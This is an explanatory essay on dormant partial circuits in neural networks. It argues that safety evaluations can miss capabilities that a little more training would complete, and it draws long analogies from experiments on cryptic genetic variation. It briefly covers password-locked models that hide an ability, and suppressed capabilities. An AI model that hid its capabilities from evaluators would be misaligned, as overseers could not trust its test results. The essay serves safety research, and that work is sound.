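# Dormant partial circuits and sudden capability gains in trained networks

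## What a dormant partial circuit is, and the argument built on it

A dormant partial circuit is a group of components in a trained neural network that provides some, but not all, of what a computation needs. The behaviour these components would support does not appear until further training supplies the rest. The idea matters mostly for safety testing. If a network can fail a test while having most of what it needs to pass, a little more training might enable it to pass, with no warning to people who relied on the earlier result.

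### Networks, tests and circuits

A neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. The weights hold everything the network has learned. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The procedure the trained network uses to produce its output is therefore not written by hand, and in most cases nobody knows what it is.

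Large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, are trained in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as feeding a network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a narrower set of example answers to imitate, or of tasks on which correct output earns a reward. Fine-tuning can take far fewer resources than pretraining, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples.

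Developers also run capability evaluations, tests meant to find out what a model can do, often to decide whether it is safe to release. According to the same report, several developers recently added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability go beyond evaluating a model from the outside and try to work out which of its internal components do what. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the term with the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already appeared once. If a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches another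 "D", the circuit raises the probability that "urs" comes next. It needs two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The first, a previous-token head, records at the position of "urs" that the token before it was "D". The second, an induction head, operates at the new "D", where it uses that record to promote "urs" as the next token.

Suppose the network has the first head but not the second. The record is present at every position, but nothing reads it. The network then has a dormant partial circuit for continuing repeated sequences, missing one part.

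### A computation with three parts

A parity task is a clearer example. A network receives a row of random ones and zeros and has to determine whether three particular digits, say the second, fifth and ninth, contain an odd number of ones. Even if the network can already add up whatever digits reach its output, it still needs three parts, one to fetch each digit.

With none of the three parts in place, the network can only guess, and it gets half the answers right. One part supplies one digit, but the network still has to guess. Two parts might supply a 1 for the second digit and a 0 for the fifth, so the count of 1s so far is odd. But the ninth digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a 1 would make the count even, so the network still gets only 50% right. With all three parts, it gets every answer right. If guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the scores for none, one, two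 and three parts are 0, 0, 0 and 100. No number of extra questions of this kind would distinguish a network with two parts from one with none.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, uses a task of this type and proves that no predictor can beat chance with an incomplete set of the relevant digits. A circuit that fetches only some of those digits therefore doesn't improve the test score, and on average the training algorithm doesn't reinforce a fetching part until all the others are in place.

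Real circuits come close to this. Dong disabled single attention heads in small public language models, across seven abilities that included subject–verb agreement and counting. In the 32 cases where the comparison was informative, removing one necessary part left a median of 17% of the ability. If each part had contributed its own share, 50% to 83% should have remained. Removing a random head did no damage. The method explains some of this drop, since Dong counts a head as a part only if removing that head alone damages the ability. Because some of the ability usually remained, a sensitive test might detect some real circuits that are missing one part.

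The number of parts in a circuit also depends on how finely it is divided. The induction circuit has two heads, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes its abrupt appearance during training to the interaction of three sub-circuits that each develop gradually. This is about as close as a real language mechanism comes to the arithmetic example, because the whole circuit appears suddenly even though its parts develop smoothly.

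### Four reasons for the same failure

A missing part is one of four explanations for a failed test, and much of the evidence people cite for "hidden" abilities supports the other three.

| Why the model fails | What the weights contain | What would produce success |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is suppressed | The complete circuit | A different prompt, or removal of whatever blocks it |
| The ability is rarely sampled | The complete circuit, working unreliably | More attempts |
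| The circuit is partial | Some of the components | Training that adds the missing parts |
| The ability is absent | None of the components specific to the task | Training that builds the circuit from nothing |

Suppression is easy to document. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that 300 ordinary responses from three models never contained a certain kind of solution, though the models could reconstruct it when researchers deliberately tried to extract it. Something similar happens during training. In the experiments of *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), generative models failed to combine concepts correctly when given plain prompts, but succeeded when the researchers added or subtracted the internal signals for particular concepts, such as "blue". Exaggerated prompts also worked, and both methods began to work at about the same point in training. This agreement is good evidence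 that the circuit was already complete and that plain prompts did not activate it. Researchers can also suppress an ability on purpose, as in password-locked models, which show the ability only when the prompt contains a password.

Rare sampling arises because language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time, so it gets all five right with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. This model will fail all 128 of 128 attempts nearly three times in four. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible,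 at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. If the model improves to 70% on each step, it solves the problem about one time in six.

A partial circuit differs because one of the five factors in the same multiplication is zero, so the product is zero however good the other four are, and no amount of sampling helps. In practice, though, a step that works once in ten thousand attempts looks the same as a step that never works. Wang and colleagues define a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling as lacking the capability. This definition is reasonable for describing what a model does today, but poor for judging how close it is to gaining the ability.

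Other definitions have the same problem. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) divides capabilities into latent ones, which prompting or steering a model's internal activity can bring out, and absent ones, which need explicit training. On that division, a capability whose circuit has nine of its ten parts counts as absent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish fine-tuning that elicits predictive structure the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches it structure it lacked. They point out that the two can start from identical test scores, and they propose to tell them apart by how many bits of generalizable information the model absorbs from the data. On this view, completing a partial circuit is teaching, but possibly a very small amount of it. None of this vocabulary is settled. Harding and Sharadin, in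 *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observe that the field had been measuring capabilities without examining what it means to have one.

Evaluators call part of this problem the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability a better method of drawing it out would show. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation method "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain tasks, changing the method mattered much more than changing the model version. But better prompts and tools close the gap only for suppressed and rarely sampled abilities, because they cannot supply a component that the weights do not contain.

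### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the reasoning from partial circuits to a problem with safety tests has four premises.

1. Training leaves partial circuits that do nothing useful yet.
2. Completing a partial circuit takes far less training than building the whole circuit from nothing.
3. Behavioural tests give partial and absent circuits the same score.
4. Models are trained further after they are tested.

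If all four hold, evaluations understate what a model may soon be able to do.

The arithmetic example raises a problem for the first premise. If training gives no credit for two parts out of three, it is unclear why a network would acquire two. Dong got networks to that point by training them on easier versions of the task one stage at a time, but ordinary training has no such curriculum. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) offers two hypotheses. A freshly initialised network may contain many fragments of circuits by chance, in which case training strengthens the useful ones and suppresses the others, including dormant ones. Or a part may first do some other useful job, as a light-detecting membrane was useful before there was an eye. The second hypothesis fits the premise better but changes its meaning, because the part is idle only with respect to the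 ability in question. Parts with no job at all may not last. When Dong stopped giving networks practice on the parts they had already built, those parts decayed, and they decayed more the longer they went without practice. The premise would fail if inspection showed that networks shortly before a sudden gain held no more of the eventual circuit than networks that never made the gain.

The second premise has some direct support. In Dong's experiments, a five-part circuit with three parts missing took a median of 5,412 training steps to form, and a three-part circuit with all three missing took 4,550. Training time depended on what was missing and hardly at all on the circuit's total size. One additional missing part could multiply the training time more than elevenfold, so having some parts already in place can save a lot of training. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a milder effect of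 the same sort in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, when they taught invented biographies to several small language models. The models learned new facts about people from their earlier training more efficiently than facts about unfamiliar people. However, this study tested facts rather than procedures, and learning "more efficiently" is a much weaker result than needing "far less training".

There is also direct evidence on the other side. Dong trained a 70-million-parameter model on plain text before showing it the data needed to form an induction circuit. With no delay, the circuit took about 500 steps to appear. After a delay of 600 steps it took about 1,100, and after 3,600 it did not appear at all in the next 4,400 steps. The previous-token head had kept developing throughout, but the model ran out of uncommitted heads that could become the missing part. Larger models were slower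 to lose the ability to learn the circuit, but none of Dong's models exceeded 1.4 billion parameters, and it is hard to know how large the effect would be in a model hundreds of times that size. A plain refutation of the premise would require a network that demonstrably held most of a circuit and still needed as much training as one that held none of it.

The third premise is true of the arithmetic test by construction, but it is less secure for better tests. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, proposes scoring each task three times: as it stands, with correct answers to the prerequisite steps supplied, and with false ones supplied. In the arithmetic example, supplying the ninth digit should allow a network that can fetch the other two to succeed, provided it can use the hint, but should not help a network that can fetch none. Even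 plain scores may contain a signal. Dong's models scored consistently below chance on multiple-choice tests shortly before the ability appeared, and nobody has yet explained why. Inspecting the network works better still. Dong used the time at which the previous-token head appeared to predict when the full induction circuit would form in six models not used to fit the formula, with a median error of 5%. The premise still stands as a claim about behaviour, but the conclusion is somewhat weaker, because evaluators with access to the weights can also inspect the network if they know which part to look for.

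The fourth premise is the least controversial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continual fine-tuning as a common way of updating deployed models, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can train it further. But much of that training would not complete a partial circuit. In Dong's 70-million-parameter model, the induction circuit formed in none of the 12 runs where the relevant passages made up 26% of the data or less, and in four of the five runs at 28%. Fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts may leave a partial circuit for a dangerous skill unchanged. The premise also matters less where developers repeat the full evaluation after every update, although those evaluations don't cover copies of the weights that other people train.

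The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier than benchmarks. This is compatible with the conclusion, since a score can overstate a model's present usefulness and still understate what the same model would do after another week of training.

The argument is still a conjecture, assembled from several lines of research done mostly for other purposes. The evidence on how circuits form comes from small networks and artificial tasks, while the worry is about the largest commercial models. Much of the evidence from larger models concerns suppressed abilities, which are real but do not depend on the argument's first two premises.

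Evolutionary biology is relevant because it provides the best-studied case of unseen variation becoming useful after conditions change. Populations carry cryptic genetic variation, meaning inherited differences that have little or no visible effect until conditions become unusual. Biologists can change the conditions and see which traits appear, so they can observe analogues of the first two premises in a system where the hidden variation is known to exist.

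## Evolution experiments on hidden genetic variation

Natural selection cannot act on an inherited difference, or variant, that does not affect survival or reproduction. Cryptic genetic variation can therefore accumulate for many generations before unusual conditions reveal it.

A genetic variant can stay hidden because its effect depends on other genes or on the environment. For example, a change in one gene may matter only in an animal that also carries a particular version of a second gene, and a slightly unstable protein may work at normal temperatures but fail in the heat. Both kinds of dependence are common, so biologists expect most populations to contain some cryptic variation.

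A variant that needs a partner gene resembles a dormant partial circuit, because the genome lacks that gene, while a variant that needs only a change of conditions is closer to a suppressed capability. The best-known experiments, on the protein Hsp90, involve both kinds.

### Hsp90 and traits that appear under stress

A protein starts as a chain and must fold into the right shape to work. Hsp90 (heat-shock protein 90), which can make up 1% to 2% of the soluble protein in a cell, is one of several proteins that help others fold and stay folded. Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla (2007), in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution*, explain how it could hide genetic differences. In an unstressed cell, Hsp90 mostly binds to signalling proteins and keeps them in a nearly finished state until a signal activates them. Heat and other stresses damage proteins throughout the cell.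 Hsp90 then binds to the damaged proteins, leaving less for the signalling ones.

Suppose an animal carries a variant that slightly weakens one step in the series of signals that shapes its eye. With plenty of Hsp90, the signal is still strong enough and the eye develops normally. With less Hsp90, a second step weakens too, the signal falls too low and the eye develops abnormally. Hsp90 can also mask a variant more directly, if the altered protein is unstable and folds properly only with a lot of help. Rutherford and colleagues think the first, indirect route is more common.

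Rutherford and Susan Lindquist had published the original experiment, on fruit flies, in 1998. They studied flies with a mutant copy of the Hsp90 gene and flies in which they had impaired the protein with a drug. A small minority developed deformities, which could affect almost any part of the adult body, including the wings, eyes and legs. The type of deformity depended on the flies' ancestry, which is good evidence that reduced Hsp90 function was revealing inherited differences, since random damage would not run in families. When Rutherford and Lindquist bred from the affected flies, the deformities became more common with each generation and soon appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90.

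Rutherford and colleagues use a threshold to explain why restoring Hsp90 doesn't hide the trait again, as it should if Hsp90 is just a mask. In an illustration with made-up numbers, an eye becomes deformed when disturbances to its development add up to 10, and a shortage of Hsp90 contributes 4. A fly whose variants contribute 7 looks normal until a shortage brings the total to 11. Breeding from affected flies combines variants that were scattered among different animals. Once a fly inherits variants worth 10 or more, its eye is deformed however much Hsp90 it has.

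On this account, the first deformed flies already had most of what the trait needed. Stress temporarily supplied the rest, and selective breeding then supplied it permanently. The breeding could start with only a few animals, as in *Modularity and intrinsic evolvability of Hsp90-buffered change*, where Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006) started each breeding line for an eye deformity from one deformed male and three or four normal-looking females.

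All of this assumes that the variants were there before the stress. Specchia and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2010 by reporting that Hsp90 helps suppress transposons, which are stretches of DNA that can move within the genome and disrupt genes. If a shortage of Hsp90 sets them moving, some of the new traits could come from new mutations. Siegal and Masel (2012) reply in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* that halving Hsp90 activity, as in the fly experiments, is enough to reveal existing variation, while mobilising transposons appears to take a much larger reduction. Their reply is persuasive for the 1998 flies, but it does not rule out new mutations under more severe stress.

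### Small eyes in cavefish and beetles

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, has sighted populations in rivers and blind populations in caves. Rohner and colleagues (2013) asked whether the river fish already carry hidden variants for smaller eyes. According to a summary from Vassar College, embryos grew up with a wider range of eye sizes if they were treated with an Hsp90 inhibitor or raised in water of low electrical conductivity, which is typical of the caves and produces a response similar to heat shock. The water result matters because fish entering the caves would have met such water, but not the drug. *Evidence for late Pleistocene origin of Astyanax mexicanus cavefish* reports that Rohner's group then bred for small eyes and obtained fish that had them even when Hsp90 was active.

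The latter paper uses the experiment to support its argument that the cave populations are young. If the river fish already carried variants for small eyes, a cave population could have lost its eyes fairly quickly, without needing new mutations. But the breeding experiment shows only that eye loss could have happened this way. To show that it did, researchers would need to identify the variants and find them in the cave populations. A meeting report, *Tenth International Symposium on the Hsp90 chaperone machine*, describes a search for the genes that was still under way in 2022.

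A common objection to this idea is that most of the variation Hsp90 hides is harmful, so a population has little to gain from releasing it. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, accept that the great majority of traits released this way in animals are detrimental. They also note that an earlier study tested the deformed eye from the 1998 flies and found it neutral, with no advantage in any environment tested.

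Their own experiment, on red flour beetles, produced an exception. They reduced Hsp90 in male pupae by blocking its gene, then mated the beetles and examined later generations. Most abnormalities, such as malformed legs, were not heritable. But 32 of 757 grandchildren had eyes with about a quarter of the normal number of facets, a trait the researchers had never seen in this population. An Hsp90-inhibiting drug produced the same small eyes in 39 of 764 offspring at a high dose and in 1 of 226 at a low dose. Two repeats of the drug experiment gave lower rates, of 0.6% and 1%. The small eyes persisted through seven generations without further interference with Hsp90.

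Sayed and colleagues compared small-eyed and normal-eyed siblings under two kinds of lighting. Under a normal cycle of light and dark, the two groups had about the same number of offspring, averaging 21.0 and 20.4 per pair. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3 offspring and normal-eyed pairs 18.3, an advantage of about a third. So a trait with no measurable benefit in one environment was useful in another. But this is one trait in one artificial environment, and most released traits are harmful.

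The beetle study also traced the trait to a gene, *atonal*, which is involved in eye development. Crossing beetles from the gene-blocking line with beetles from the drug line produced only small-eyed offspring, so the same gene was responsible in both. A new mutation would be unlikely to hit the same gene in two separate experiments, so the variant was probably present from the start. But *atonal* is a weak analogy for a mechanism with missing parts, because a beetle with two copies of the small-eye variant isn't missing anything. The variant is recessive, so it normally affects only animals that inherit it from both parents. A rare recessive variant can go unseen for a long time even if Hsp90 does nothing to hide it.

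Studies in yeast and zebrafish suggest that Hsp90 does not mask all genetic variation. In yeast, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues (2016) found that Hsp90 tends to reduce the effects of variants from natural populations but increase the effects of new mutations, which selection has had little chance to remove. They propose that selection eliminates variants with visible effects, so the survivors are disproportionately those that Hsp90 masks. *Hsp90 Selectively Modulates Phenotype in Vertebrate Development* (Yeyati, Bancewicz and colleagues, 2007) reports that in zebrafish, a dose of Hsp90 inhibitor too low to affect normal fish worsened the defect caused by one mutation and eased the defect caused by another. Hidden variation may still be common, but the hidden variation in a population depends heavily on what selection has already removed.

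### An RNA enzyme with some of the mutations it needs

The Hsp90 experiments show that hidden variation exists and that selection can use it. They don't measure how much it speeds up adaptation, which would require a comparison with a population that has none. They also concern reduced or deformed body parts, which are usually easier to produce than new working ones. *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme* (Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner, 2011) addressed both problems by evolving molecules in test tubes.

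An RNA enzyme is an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. Hayden and colleagues used one about 200 units long that cuts another piece of RNA at a particular bond. In the first stage, they put two populations, lines A and B, through ten generations of mutation, adding an average of one new mutation per molecule each generation. After each round they kept only the molecules that could still cut RNA. They treated both lines the same way, except that they also exposed line B to a chemical that destabilises folded RNA. By the tenth generation, fewer than 1% of the molecules in the sample were free of mutations, but neither population had become measurably better or worse at cutting.

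In the second stage, the researchers changed the target by replacing an oxygen atom at the bond with a sulfur atom. The original enzyme can cut this version, but less efficiently. They took about ten trillion molecules from each line and the same number from the original population as a control. They then reduced the mutation rate to about a sixth of its earlier level and selected over eight generations for the ability to cut the new target.

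| Population | History before the new target | Average improvement per generation, up to generation 5 | Share with all four Azo* mutations at generation 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From line A | Ten generations of hidden mutations | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| From line B | The same, plus the destabilising chemical | 15.5% | 23% |
| Control | None of those ten generations | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The populations with hidden variation therefore adapted about eight and six times as fast as the control. Some later accounts, such as *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* (Harrisson, Pavlova and colleagues, 2014), give only the figure of six. Both figures come from generation 5, when the gap was widest, and the experiment had only one control population.

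Sequencing showed why line B had an advantage. The best version of the enzyme that took over in line B, which Hayden and colleagues named Azo*, has four mutations and cuts the new target at more than twice the original rate. They found no molecule with all four mutations in either line A or line B before the target changed, but by the end of the first stage many molecules in line B already had two or three. In the first generation of the control, none had three and a fraction of a percent had two.

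This experiment is the closest match in this section to a dormant partial circuit. The researchers inserted each of the four mutations separately into the original enzyme and tested it on the old target. Three made no significant difference to its activity, and the fourth reduced it by a third. A molecule with three of the four mutations was therefore no better at the task it was being selected for, but it needed one more change to become much better at a different task. Such molecules were uncommon, as only about 10% of the sample from the tenth generation had even one of the four mutations. But in a population of trillions, a small percentage is still a great many molecules, and selection can start from just a few. A neural network has no such population, because its training adjusts one set of weights.

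The result from line A is harder to fit into this picture. Its most successful molecule was missing a stretch and had seven other mutations, and it did not work at all when Hayden and colleagues tested it alone. It worked only when mixed with functioning enzymes, apparently by joining with them. The sixfold figure from line B is therefore better evidence that having some of the parts helps than the eightfold figure from line A.

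### From yellow to green

Wagner's group later ran a similar experiment in living bacteria, using a protein that glows yellow. Zheng, Payne and Wagner repeatedly mutated the gene for the protein and discarded any bacteria that were not yellow enough, so mutations built up while the colour stayed the same. They then selected for green, both in these populations and in controls without the extra variation. This account of the design comes from the Santa Fe Institute (2019), where Wagner is an external professor.

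The populations with hidden variation became greener than the controls and reached several solutions that the controls did not find, while the controls converged on similar ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the order in which mutations can occur. Some combinations of mutations work well together but require an early mutation that is useless or slightly harmful on its own, and selection for green would normally eliminate bacteria that carried it. The earlier selection for yellow got the populations past this difficulty, because bacteria could carry such a mutation without penalty as long as they stayed yellow enough. The arithmetic example in the previous section has the same difficulty, since a network gets no credit for having two of the three parts.

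Strong selection for an existing function can prepare a protein for a new one better than letting mutations accumulate freely. Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020), in *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, put populations through four generations of strong, weak or no selection for yellow, followed by four generations of selection for green. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow became the greenest. They had acquired mutations that made the protein fold more reliably, so it could better tolerate the further changes that green required. The amount of stored variation therefore mattered less than whether the protein still worked well.

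### When spare copies decay

Gene duplication seems to let one copy of a gene keep doing the old job while the other is free to change. The geneticist Susumu Ohno proposed in 1970 that many new genes arise this way. However, mutations ruin genes far more often than they improve them, so the spare copy may stop working long before it gains a useful function.

Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, gave bacteria either one or two working copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein that glows both green and blue. They put the bacteria through five rounds of mutation and selection, with three replicates of each set-up. A spare copy gave some protection at first. In the first round, mutation destroyed the glow in 74% of the single-copy variants and 59% of the double-copy ones. The 59% is close to the 55% (0.74 × 0.74) expected if each copy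 fails independently 74% of the time.

The double-copy populations also accumulated more mutations and reached useful combinations earlier. Yet when Mihajlovic and colleagues selected for green, these populations did not improve faster relative to where they had started. One of the two copies was already inactive in 38% of cells after one generation, and in 81% after four. The researchers suggest that this decay is why reaching useful combinations earlier did not lead to faster improvement. The experiment used a very high mutation rate, about two changes to each copy of the protein per generation, so spare genes in nature would decay more slowly, but useful mutations would also arrive more slowly.

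Dong's neural networks lost unpractised parts in much the same way. In both cases, nothing preserves a part that contributes nothing to current performance, which is a problem for the first premise of the argument about safety tests.

Parts last longer if they have some other use. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes a protein assembled from four units, in which about 6% of harmful mutations to one gene copy also disrupt the product of the other. Selection removes organisms with those mutations, which helps keep both copies intact. A variant can even spread because of a second effect. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* (Duveau and Félix, 2012) examines a change in the gene *nath-10* in laboratory worms. The change's influence on the development of the egg-laying organ is normally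 invisible, but it also affects sperm number and the rate of egg-laying, and it gives worms a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. This parallels the suggestion that parts of a circuit in a trained network first arise because they do some other useful job.

### How far the speed-ups generalise

The sixfold and eightfold figures for the RNA enzyme count only the generations after the target changed. Lines A and B had already been through ten generations of mutation, and the control had not. Counting those generations would remove much or all of the advantage. Hidden variation mainly moved part of the search earlier rather than shortening it overall. For anyone who tests a population, or a model, just before conditions change, the later period is what matters, and the difference in that period was large.

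It is also hard to predict which populations will adapt quickly. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) evolved four related versions of an enzyme towards the same new function. One version performed poorly at first but finished significantly higher than the others, so an initial test of the new function would have underestimated its potential.

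Counting the missing mutations may not help either. Bendixsen, Collet and colleagues (2019), in *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation*, studied two RNA enzymes that differ at 14 positions. They made all 16,384 possible combinations of the differences, measured how well each one performed both enzymes' reactions, and used the measurements to simulate evolution from one function to the other. A period of neutral drift beforehand sped up adaptation, as in Hayden's experiment. The speed also varied consistently with the starting sequence, but it was unrelated to the number of mutations between that sequence and the best one. It depended instead on how well neighboring sequences performed, since a population can get stuck a few mutations away from a good sequence if the steps in between make it worse. Dong's networks were more predictable, because their training time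 depended mainly on which parts were missing.

The sixfold figure has no equivalent from wild populations, because nobody can rerun their history with a control population that lacks hidden variation. The laboratory populations also had unusual advantages. They experienced much more mutation than most organisms do, and the researchers chose a new task that was close to the old one. The original RNA enzyme could already cut the new target to some extent, so selection could act on that ability from the first generation. A natural population may face a change for which it has no useful variants, and researchers mainly use population-genetic models to estimate how often that happens. Bacteria that have lost and then regained their flagella, the filaments they swim with, are a useful case because the starting genome, the missing function and the mutations that restored it are all known.

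## Traits that returned or appeared after a few mutations

The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* swims with flagella. A transcription factor called FleQ switches on the genes that build them. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA near certain genes and control how actively the cell uses them. In *Evolutionary rewiring of bacterial regulatory networks*, Taylor, Mulley and colleagues (2015) inactivated the *fleQ* gene and a gene for a slippery substance that lets the bacteria slide, so the cells could not move. The cells still had all the genes for building flagella, but nothing switched them on.

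### How the bacteria swam again

The researchers placed the bacteria on soft agar, a jelly that swimming cells can spread through. Cells that can't move use up the food around them and starve, so any mutant that can swim has an enormous advantage. Swimming returned in as little as 96 hours, according to *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* (Taylor and Rice, 2026), a review of nearly a decade of work on these bacteria.

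It returned in two steps, both involving another transcription factor, NtrC, which normally switches on genes for taking up nitrogen.

1. The first mutation was in one of three genes that regulate nitrogen use, most often *ntrB* in later experiments. NtrB activates NtrC, and Taylor and colleagues infer that the mutation left the cell with far more active NtrC than it needed. The excess switched on the flagellum genes, and the bacteria swam slowly.
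2. The second mutation was in the gene for NtrC itself, usually in or near the part of the protein that binds DNA. Activity of the flagellum genes rose to normal levels, activity of the nitrogen genes fell, and the bacteria swam faster.

The same two steps occurred in many separate populations and in two strains of the species. High nitrogen levels are toxic to bacteria with the *ntrB* mutation. Starvation on the agar plate may have reduced this harm, and may also have raised NtrC activity before any mutation occurred.

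A shortage of Hsp90 is enough to produce the eye deformities, but a change of conditions alone could not restore swimming. The bacteria had lost FleQ and needed a new connection between a regulator and the flagellum genes. In this respect they resembled a network with a dormant partial circuit. But almost the whole mechanism was in place, and one mutation was enough to supply a crude version of the missing part.

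### Which regulators could take over

FleQ and NtrC belong to a family of 22 transcription factors in this bacterium, several of which resemble FleQ more closely than NtrC does. In *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes*, Shepherd, Pierce and Taylor (2023) deleted *ntrC* as well and waited six weeks to see whether any of the others could replace FleQ.

| Regulators deleted | Populations tested | Share that swam again within six weeks | Average time until the first swimmers |
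|---|---|---|---|
| FleQ | 22 | 100% | 4.2 days |
| FleQ and NtrC | 160 | 9.4% | 18.7 days |
| FleQ, NtrC and PFLU1132 | 192 | 0% | None appeared |

In the second group, a little-studied relative of FleQ called PFLU1132 took over FleQ's role. All 15 of the first swimmers had a mutation in the gene for the protein thought to activate PFLU1132. When Shepherd and colleagues inserted the most common of these mutations into bacteria that could not swim, it restored swimming by itself, but these bacteria moved less than a third as far as the equivalent NtrC mutants.

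The mutation also worked in bacteria that still had NtrC, so NtrC had not been blocking the second route. That route had gone unnoticed only because the first was much quicker.

Shepherd and colleagues identify three properties that help a regulator take over: a mutation can easily make it highly active, the cell can easily produce a lot of it, and it already binds weakly to the genes it would control. NtrC has an unusual advantage in the first two because it increases its own production. A single mutation can therefore make it both more active and more abundant, whereas PFLU1132 needs a separate mutation for each.

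The zero successes in 192 populations in the table's third row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 1.5%, so other regulators might still have worked. Taylor and Rice also describe a later experiment in which researchers artificially raised production of other members of the family, and six more regulators could then take over after further mutations. In an ordinary cell, these regulators were too scarce for one or two mutations to recruit them.

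Every regulator that restored swimming was a relative of FleQ. Taylor and Rice argue that a regulator could do this only if it already had at least a weak tendency to bind to the flagellum genes, which unrelated regulators lack. The evidence for this tendency is mostly indirect, resting on family resemblance and changes in gene activity. It's also unclear how specific the binding is. Taylor and colleagues originally saw extra activity only in nitrogen and flagellum genes, whereas the 2023 paper reports increases in 70% of the genes that the whole family controls. The second figure suggests that large amounts of active NtrC switch on almost any gene NtrC can bind to.

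Which mutation comes first can depend on DNA differences that have no effect on how the cell works. Horton, Flanagan and colleagues (2021), in *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution*, found that 23 of 24 populations of one strain regained swimming through the same change to a single DNA letter in *ntrB*. After the researchers made six nearby changes that left the NtrB protein unchanged, none of the new populations regained swimming through that mutation. Making the reverse changes in a related strain raised the share of populations that did so from 0% to 80%. Knowing which parts two bacteria have and lack is therefore not enough to predict how each will recover.

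### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

The flagellum experiments restored an old ability, but the best-known case of a new ability comes from a long-term experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria live on a small daily ration of glucose. Their medium also contains plenty of citrate, which they could eat if they could get it into the cell. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that imports citrate, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present, as it is in Lenski's flasks.

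After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to use citrate, at first very weakly. By 33,000 generations, bacteria that used it better were taking over and the population had grown several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other 11 populations had done the same after 30 years.

The ability might have needed just one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. Or earlier mutations, with no visible connection to citrate, might have made the final step possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these two explanations in a paper published in 2008. Lenski's group had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so the researchers could revive bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again. If the ability needed just one rare mutation, early and late bacteria should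 have been equally likely to gain it.

Across the replays, 270 clones (populations each grown from a single cell) produced 17 new citrate users, which came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that none appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The ability was very rare even in the later clones.

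Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, identified the final step by sequencing the bacteria. A stretch of DNA containing the silent gene *citT* had been duplicated, which put one copy next to a promoter, a DNA switch, that is active in oxygen. When the researchers built this arrangement into a late clone that could not use citrate, the clone gained the ability, but only weakly. It began growing on citrate more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, although the experiment moves bacteria to fresh medium every day. Adding many copies of the new arrangement made growth on citrate strong.

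The researchers also put many copies of the switched-on gene into the original strain and into clones from three lineages that had coexisted in the population. All of them could then grow on citrate, but the original strain and two of the lineages grew poorly. The third lineage, where the ability had evolved, grew better. It had also done best in the replays, where 8 of its 37 clones produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two lineages combined. Blount and colleagues conclude that at least two earlier mutations had prepared this lineage for the last step. These mutations made that step work better, but they were not strictly necessary if the cell had enough copies of the switched-on gene.

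A mutation that helps prepare for an ability can later hinder its improvement. *Genetic and biochemical dissection of complex evolved traits in bacteria* describes a mutation affecting the enzyme citrate synthase that arose before the bacteria could use citrate. The mutation became harmful once they used citrate heavily, and a later change corrected the problem.

### Was the long wait necessary?

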